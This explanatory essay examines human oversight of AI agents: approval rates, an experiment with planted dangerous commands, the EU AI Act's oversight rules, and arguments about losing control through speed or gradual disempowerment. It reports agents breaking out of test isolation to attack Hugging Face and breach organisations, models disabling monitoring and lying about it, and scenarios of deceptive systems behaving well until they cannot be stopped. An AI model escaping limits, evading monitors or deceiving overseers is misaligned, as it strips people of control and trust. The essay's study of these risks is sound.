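Stories like Challenger's may seem neater than the events were because we know how they ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People judged the outcome they had heard about to have been more likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

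Investigators face the same temptation, and they also start from a biased sample. If 100 plants each have an unresolved warning on file and one of them explodes, investigators will find the warning at that plant and call it a missed signal, without visiting the other 99. The O-rings were among hundreds of components whose failure could have destroyed a space shuttle, and engineers worried about others that never destroyed one.

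The objection applies strongly to any claim that an accident was obvious, but some of the evidence dates from before the accidents. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, warned his managers in writing six months before the Challenger accident that the joint could fail and kill a crew. Vaughan's book came out seven years before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Nobody had used her theory to predict that accident, but the pattern she described recurred.

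Experiments avoid the problem. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people judged managers whose projects had narrowly escaped failure about as favourably as those whose projects had simply succeeded. People who knew about earlier near misses were also more willing to take the same risk again. These results support one step in Vaughan's explanation, that people interpret a lucky escape as a success. They don't show how often organisations drift into accidents, which would require measuring the safety margins of many organisations in advance and seeing which ones later had accidents.

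### Checks that don't wait for an accident

A safeguard that nobody uses can be broken for a long time without anyone knowing. Suppose a standby pump breaks once in ten years on average, and staff discover this only when they test it. If they test it once a year, each failure will go unnoticed for about six months on average, so the pump will be out of order roughly 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

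Trial shutdowns apply the same principle to larger systems. Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours. If a backup is missing, engineers find out while they are at their desks. A similar exercise at Knight Capital might have revealed that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

A good drill measures how long the whole response takes, from the first warning until the system is safe, and compares that with the time available. Before an airliner can enter service, its manufacturer must show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds, in the dark and with half the exits blocked. In the Airbus A380's test in 2006, 873 people got out in 78 seconds. They were healthy volunteers who knew an evacuation was coming, so real passengers would probably be slower.

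Near-miss reports, such as those NASA has collected from pilots since 1976, reveal problems that no drill has covered. A fall in the number of reports is hard to interpret, because people may be making fewer mistakes or may have stopped admitting them. Airlines can compare the reports with data from flight recorders, which log an unstable approach whether or not the pilot reports it.

Checks can cause harm too. The test at Three Mile Island probably left the valves shut. The operators at Chernobyl had good reason to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps after a blackout, but the reactor exploded during the test. A trial shutdown needs its own limits and someone with the authority to call it off.

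The rule of three applies to drills as well. Ten successful drills in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and it would take about 300 in a row to lower that limit to 1%. Drills therefore can't prove that an emergency stop is almost perfectly reliable, though a single drill can show that it was never connected.

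## How well people supervise AI agents

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs, searching the web and sending messages. Agents sometimes work for an hour or more without anyone stepping in. The people supervising an agent can normally stop it at any time. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about whether they notice in time when they should stop it.

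### Five requirements

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells a programming agent called Claude Code, keeps a log of occasions when its agents did more than their users wanted. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on his own computer.

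To prevent the deletion, the user needs five things. He has to see the command (information), see it before the agent runs it (time), and understand that it affects his colleagues' work as well as his own (competence). His employer has to let him refuse (authority), and his refusal has to stop the agent (a means of stopping it). If he lacks any of these, his control is nominal.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. They consider oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a company can't show that its oversight works just by appointing a supervisor. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do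 so.

A supervisor can bring knowledge to the job, but she depends on her employer to give her enough time and on the designer to show her what the agent is about to do. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from slower work in which developers look for patterns over days or weeks, and a company may do only one of these well.

Liu and Xu add that people must be able to trace responsibility for a decision to someone afterwards. That helps victims and courts, but it doesn't stop the agent, and the blame may fall on whoever happened to be supervising it.

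### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as when one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. In *active loss of control*, an AI system undermines human control over it, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. In *passive loss of control*, people stop meaningfully overseeing the system, for example because they rely on it too much to check it.

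The condition about regaining control is strict. If an agent escapes its limits for three days and its owner then shuts it down, the case doesn't qualify. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses a less strict standard, which covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Barrett and colleagues treat loss of control as a failure somewhere in a control loop. The supervisor may receive wrong information, misunderstand how the system works, or send a correction that arrives too late.

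Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control and name three conditions for it. The system must be able to undermine control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. People decide these factors directly, but they can only influence how a model tends to behave.

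In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of people losing control of them in this severe sense. In laboratory tests, some models had disabled simulated monitoring and then produced false statements about doing so, but typically these models failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe outcomes are.

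Passive loss of control doesn't require the agent to do anything unusual, and it is easier to measure.

### What users approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve its actions before carrying them out. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's earlier figures, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for tasks.

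The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97%. Users may also reject a plan simply because they want something different. Still, the gap suggests that people pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge.

Many users also turned off permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses these requests.

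Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages, and typically lasts 45 seconds.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

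That may be partly true, but users interrupted mainly for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists was specifically that the agent was about to do something dangerous.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, which are the hardest to check. Involvement drops partly because people can't practically approve every step of a task that has hundreds. Claude made these estimates and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

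### A test with one dangerous command

Approval rates can't show how many dangerous requests people miss, because nobody knows how many of the requests were dangerous. To measure how many they miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what.

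The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic ran the same commands through its automatic check, an AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions. The check blocked 89% of the commands. The published totals are enough to calculate how often the testers and the check agreed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
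| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

If a command could run only when both the person and the check approved it, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. People refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to catch. If the two had failed independently, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed, but they refused 6.

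The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Mackworth's dial-watchers, by contrast, knew what to look for because he had told them, and they still caught most of the signals after two hours.

The 13.6% rate may not apply to all reviewers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer guarding her company's customer records would probably review more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and it published the result to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. Even so, reviewers would have to do several times better on their own projects to match the automatic check.

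Anthropic also studied sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work. An AI model also graded the sessions.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant approval requests. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He worries more about outsiders who hide instructions in material that an agent reads than about an agent's own mistakes. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test this danger with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten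 times, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on. By the rule of three, no successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%, even if attackers never adapt. The repetitions add less evidence than they seem to, because ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent.

### Code that nobody reads

A programmer usually submits a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this safeguard at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

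By April 2026, output per developer had nearly doubled, and the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
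| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares don't show how much the total number of pull requests grew. If it grew about threefold over the same period, people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment than before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and the remaining pull requests got a quick approval or went to a machine.

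Approving a change without comment isn't necessarily careless, since a small, clean change may not need any. Reviewers also gave AI-written code at least some scrutiny. After the target was set, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable ones, and drew about 9% more human comments.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But this measure doesn't capture faults that nobody has found yet or code that is getting harder to maintain. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may also take longer to find. These results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on what staff could spend on it, so they can't show what is typical.

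*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers' experience, also describes fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. The developers nevertheless found that AI review helped with quality and speed. Some companies go further and prohibit human review. The study quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

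### How long three incidents went undiscovered

Supervisors see an approval request before the agent acts. But in three incidents in 2026, the companies responsible found out only after agents had done something they shouldn't have.

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' skill at cyber attacks in an environment meant to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One person spending ten seconds on each message or file would have needed more than 194 hours to read them all, and the attack lasted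 72 hours at most.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during security tests, in cases going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been misconfigured.

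| What happened | When | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 days after it ended |
| An OpenAI agent opened Medicare files | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Claude models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Up to 4 months |

The last delay is an upper limit, because Anthropic must have found out before it told the public. The developers may also have spent part of each delay working out what had happened. But in all three cases, by the time the developer understood what its agents had done, it was too late to intervene, and a stop button could only have prevented a repetition.

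Three incidents are too few to estimate a typical delay, and the sample is biased because it leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered. Any average over the known cases will therefore be too short. The Hugging Face attack also had a victim who could notice it, whereas an agent that only reads a file may leave nothing but a line in a log. Real-time approval can't help with actions that nobody sees, so companies also need people or software to check the logs soon afterwards.

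The July break-in at Hugging Face was an active loss of control in a mild sense, because the agents broke through the limits that OpenAI had set. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, because OpenAI contained them. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, so it is poor evidence that the agents were trying to escape human control.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

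Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products, as well as systems for uses the Act lists, such as the administration of justice and access to education.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. Under Article 26, the organisation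 that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The two articles cover four of the five requirements for preventing a harmful action: information, competence, authority and a means of stopping the system. The fifth is time, and neither article specifies how much a reviewer must have, although the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires could include it.

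These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products, but in mid-2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Many agents will still fall outside them. An ordinary programming agent, for example, isn't high-risk under the Act because writing software is not one of the listed uses.

Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 relies too heavily on people being able to follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and to halt or reverse its actions. An automatic stop needs foreseeable failures and a safe state, which agents often lack because they work in unfamiliar situations and take actions that can't be undone, such as sending e-mails. Gardhouse and colleagues also see a gap in the Act, which requires suppliers to design and explain oversight measures but doesn't clearly oblige the organisation using the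 system to carry them out.

A named reviewer could therefore satisfy the wording and still have only nominal control. Suppose a benefits office appoints one well-trained officer to oversee an agent that decides 1,200 claims a day. She has full authority to overrule the agent and a button to stop it. But in an eight-hour day she has only 24 seconds per claim, even for claims with 40 pages of medical evidence. If the agent wrongly rejects someone, the office can name her as the person who approved the decision.

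But Article 14 says people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could decide that 24 seconds per claim is too short. The office could instead have the officer examine a random sample and every rejection above a certain amount, since Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Much will depend on the technical standards, which the European Commission expects in late 2026, and on whether regulators check how reviewers spend their day.

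### Fewer decisions, inside firmer limits

Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic gains if customers can leave its agents running. But its experiment, in which people missed most of the dangerous commands, supports the argument, as does what happened to code review at the company He and colleagues studied.

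One alternative is to restrict what an agent can do before it starts. An agent without access to a customer database can't delete it, even if its user approves the deletion. Willison prefers this approach, and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Liu and Xu would match the restrictions to the risk. They would let AI handle routine tasks such as data entry by itself, require human supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and leave the final decision to people when the risk is high, as with surgical robots.

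Companies can then have people review only the actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible, so someone who approved just those would get 8 requests for every 1,000 actions. Claude made this estimate too, from limited context, so a company would have to check the figure against its own work. The approach also relies on software recognising an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

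Automatic checks can reduce the number of decisions further. An earlier version of Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The check would flag about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones. A person who reviewed only those would make 48 decisions instead of 10,000, and one in six would involve danger instead of one in 1,000. The higher proportion of dangerous actions should also help her concentrate, since people overlook far fewer targets when targets are common.

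About two dangerous actions would still get through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, so the number could be as low as one or as high as three. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The check is also an AI model from the same company as the agent, so the two may miss the same dangers. To reduce this problem, Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the check so that a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

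When an action is flagged in Claude Code, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task instead of passing the action to a person. The software goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make the check the default in most of its Claude apps as well. It still advises people to review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with its experiment if the reviewer sees a few important requests, knows what is at stake and has time to read them.

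All of this depends on the limits working. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, and the Claude models reached real organisations from what should have been a test. Both companies' limits failed to contain their agents, much as Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that wasn't connected to anything. Before an agent starts work in a closed environment, an engineer can try to reach the outside from within it and confirm that the attempt fails.

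## Whether AI will follow the path of cars and aircraft

Cars and airliners became safer over many decades, while people investigated crashes, changed designs and passed laws. Some people doubt that AI will give them that much time. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace and two colleagues, breaks this worry into steps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Like Wiener, Grace and colleagues use the example of a driver who has no time to react. Their argument runs as follows:

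1. AI may cause very rapid changes in technology and society.
2. Faster change leaves people less able to control events, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
3. The pace could become so fast that people play almost no part in what happens.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by human standards.

"Speed" can mean that AI systems act faster than the people they replace, that developers produce new AI systems faster than earlier inventors improved their machines, that AI helps people invent other things, such as weapons, faster, or that society changes faster as a result. These don't have to happen together. For example, an agent that sends a thousand wrong messages a minute is a problem even if nobody builds a better one.

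### How fast AI is improving

Grace and colleagues concede that AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have. The best measurements of speed cover only how fast developers improve their models.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in spring 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can leave the model unsupervised for two working days.

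METR has also studied whether AI is speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) puts the estimate from Anthropic's own benchmark index at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

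The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica points out. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

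Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that publishing it could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

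Even a modest acceleration in AI progress matters to an institution that takes a fixed time to respond. Suppose a legislature needs three years to pass a law on AI. In that time, developers make as much progress as they used to make in six years if the pace has doubled, or in a little over four if it has risen 1.4-fold.

### How fast AI spreads

Better models change little until people use them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that widespread use will take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work before they could benefit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted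 for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Safety slows adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which can't help warn a doctor who hasn't noticed the infection. Driverless cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a few hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes could cause serious harm.

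This is a strong argument against expecting all of society to change as fast as benchmark scores improve. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, and the events of 2026 fit that view less well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital or regulator could refuse them.

AI can also spread quickly in programming. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled in just over a year. Programming is a large part of AI research, so AI may spread fastest in the work that produces more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take over that work gradually, without a single moment when AI starts improving itself. Evidence from Anthropic fits this so far, since its researchers told METR they use AI mainly as an assistant.

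### Whether speed takes control away

Faster change doesn't have to reduce control if people also respond faster. Grace and colleagues list this as an objection to their own argument. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed software unusual inputs to find faults. Programmers can use these tools to repair weaknesses before attackers find them. As with Wiener's machines, control depends on how fast the danger grows compared with how fast people can correct it.

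But AI speeds up some parts of a response much more than others. Suppose a company needs four days to find a weakness, one day to write a repair, and five days to test it and install it everywhere. If AI makes finding the weakness and writing the repair ten times faster, the whole response takes 5.5 days instead of 10. Suppose AI also makes attackers ten times faster, so that an attack that used to take 20 days takes two. The company would once have finished the repair ten days before the attack, but now it finishes 3.5 days after.

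Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real tasks need superhuman speed, and that when one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part. This is the best answer to the claim that people could end up with almost no part in events. But such automation, like any automatic limit, depends on somebody foreseeing what can go wrong. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and the hardest case for their argument is Virilio's commander, who loses if he pauses to think.

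If people did lose most of their influence, the result would depend on what guided events instead. Grace and colleagues note that deliberate steering may never have mattered much to the survival of civilisation. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, and people now live much longer than they did before it. But governments did have to agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

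People within AI companies disagree about handing authority to AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend.

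The argument from speed may also be too broad. The railway, the telegraph and electronic trading all made events faster, so someone could have used the same four steps to predict that each would end human control. One reply is that people still had to read telegraph messages and decide what to do, whereas an AI agent can also judge and act. This makes the argument more plausible but narrower, because the danger then comes from speed combined with delegation.

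In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly reject the simple rule that more capable AI is more dangerous. They consider capability together with factors such as autonomy, access to other systems and weak safeguards, and ask for separate evidence at each stage between a first failure and a permanent disaster. Grace and colleagues agree that the burden of proof should be high for an event as extreme as the destruction of humanity.

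### What made cars and aircraft safer

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, thinks safety is part of progress. His essay *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, on The Roots of Progress, describes how early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many had to have their hands amputated, and how companies once sold drugs without testing them. People found and fixed the causes of such harms, and later began to demand tests before a product went on sale. Crawford wants technologists to look for AI's risks and solve them in the same way. He also warns against excessive caution, which he blames for stunting nuclear power. An early example of such caution came in the 1820s, when an opponent of the railways wanted Parliament to limit trains to eight or nine miles per hour.

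Crawford wrote when AI mostly meant chatbots and image generators. His history fits cars and aircraft well, but they had several advantages that AI only partly shares.

One is that most failures are visible and leave plenty of people alive to learn from them, as a crash does. AI failures have been survivable so far too, but they are easier to miss. OpenAI, for example, was slow to discover the Medicare incident. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can usually trace harm to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

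Aircraft designs also stay in service long enough for people to learn from them. Airlines have flown the Airbus A320 since 1988, so lessons from an early accident could protect passengers on similar aircraft for decades. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. An investigator who took two months to understand a fault in one model might find that customers had already switched to another.

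However, AI developers can gather experience much faster than airlines. By the rule of three, they need about 3 million tasks without a fault to show that it affects fewer than one task in a million, and a popular agent might do that many in days. They can also send a repair to every copy. This works for common faults that somebody notices, but it helps much less with a fault that appears once in a billion tasks, or one that appears only when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't.

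Safety also improves when the people who cause harm have to pay for it. American steamboat and meatpacking companies once competed by cutting corners, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of competition ends when regulation makes companies bear the cost. They think poor safety helped put Cruise and Uber behind Waymo in driverless cars. But Hugging Face hadn't accepted the risk of OpenAI's agents as a customer might. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with new safety laws, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. However, no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a powerful company's eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation if it had already brought down civilisation.

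Aviation has independent investigators and shared data as well. In 1997, American airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and agreed not to compete on safety. Its analysts use recordings from ordinary flights to find dangers before they cause a crash, such as runways where approaches are becoming too fast. Higgins argues in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that AI companies mostly work on safety separately and react after something goes wrong, as early aviation companies did. He suggests a similar joint body for AI and a button that lets users report unsafe answers to that body.

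AI has some outside investigators, including METR, which examined Anthropic's research and the attack on Hugging Face. But accident investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, while METR depends on what companies agree to show it and let it publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they haven't fully kept this promise, because they have trade secrets to protect.

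People can usually bring a car or an aircraft to a safe stop by pulling over or landing. AI developers can usually stop a training run too, though they lose time and money. Agents are harder to stop safely, because one that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable. If hospitals and banks came to depend on AI for work that none of their staff could still do, switching it off would itself be dangerous.

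### Losing control gradually

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever seized power. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI could do most of people's work more cheaply, leaders would have less reason to care what people want. These losses of influence could also reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could lobby governments that no longer relied on income tax.

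Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial parallel. Many of their governments collect little tax from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has when its government stops needing people's work. Citizens might also keep their influence by owning shares in automated companies, or by using AI to monitor what officials do.

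Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to prevent much of this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But that gives companies no reason to keep people in charge of AI that works well, which is the kind Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about. Their argument rests more on incentives than on measurements. The code reviews at He and colleagues' company do show people giving up oversight under pressure to produce more, though its managers could still reverse that decision. Sienicki and Sienicki consider delegation an existential problem only if people permanently lose any realistic way to take authority back.

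### Losing control suddenly

Others expect people to lose control much faster, through *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds a better version of itself without human guidance and that version does the same. Whether this leads to a sudden jump in capability depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and the last takes only seven weeks. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, ten doublings take 16 years.

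METR's results don't show which of these is closer to the truth, because they cover one company and the acceleration began only about a year ago. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he thinks it would probably kill everyone if it came that quickly.

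People wouldn't lose control of AI just because it improved quickly, since they could refuse to give the improved system access to anything important. But a capable system with harmful goals might behave well while people could still stop it, and act on those goals only when they no longer could. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity would have only one chance to get such a system right. If so, a good safety record would not show that the system would remain safe, and people could not learn from the first disaster as they did with aircraft.

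Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, can examine a model's internals, and can use AI to help. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. But open theft is easy to detect, whereas a deceptive system would behave well on the minor tasks, so passing them would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

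The disagreement is therefore partly about whether detection will keep up with deception. In the tests Bengio and colleagues describe, most of the models that disabled monitoring were incompetent or got caught. That is somewhat reassuring for now, but OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, according to NDTV Profit.

### The pauses of 2026

Since September, Amodei has argued that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Developers held back several times that autumn. Lotz describes OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's delay, and in September Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a planned release.

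| Developer | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models, in September | A model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, from November until at least January | To improve security and alignment; the company says there was no incident |

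These cases show that developers could still decide whether to continue, at least when they noticed a problem. Both times, OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong. Car makers and airlines usually did the same, and their products became much safer. But this approach works only if the first failure is visible and does limited damage. The shelved release is the more encouraging of OpenAI's two cases because a test revealed the problem before the public could use the model.

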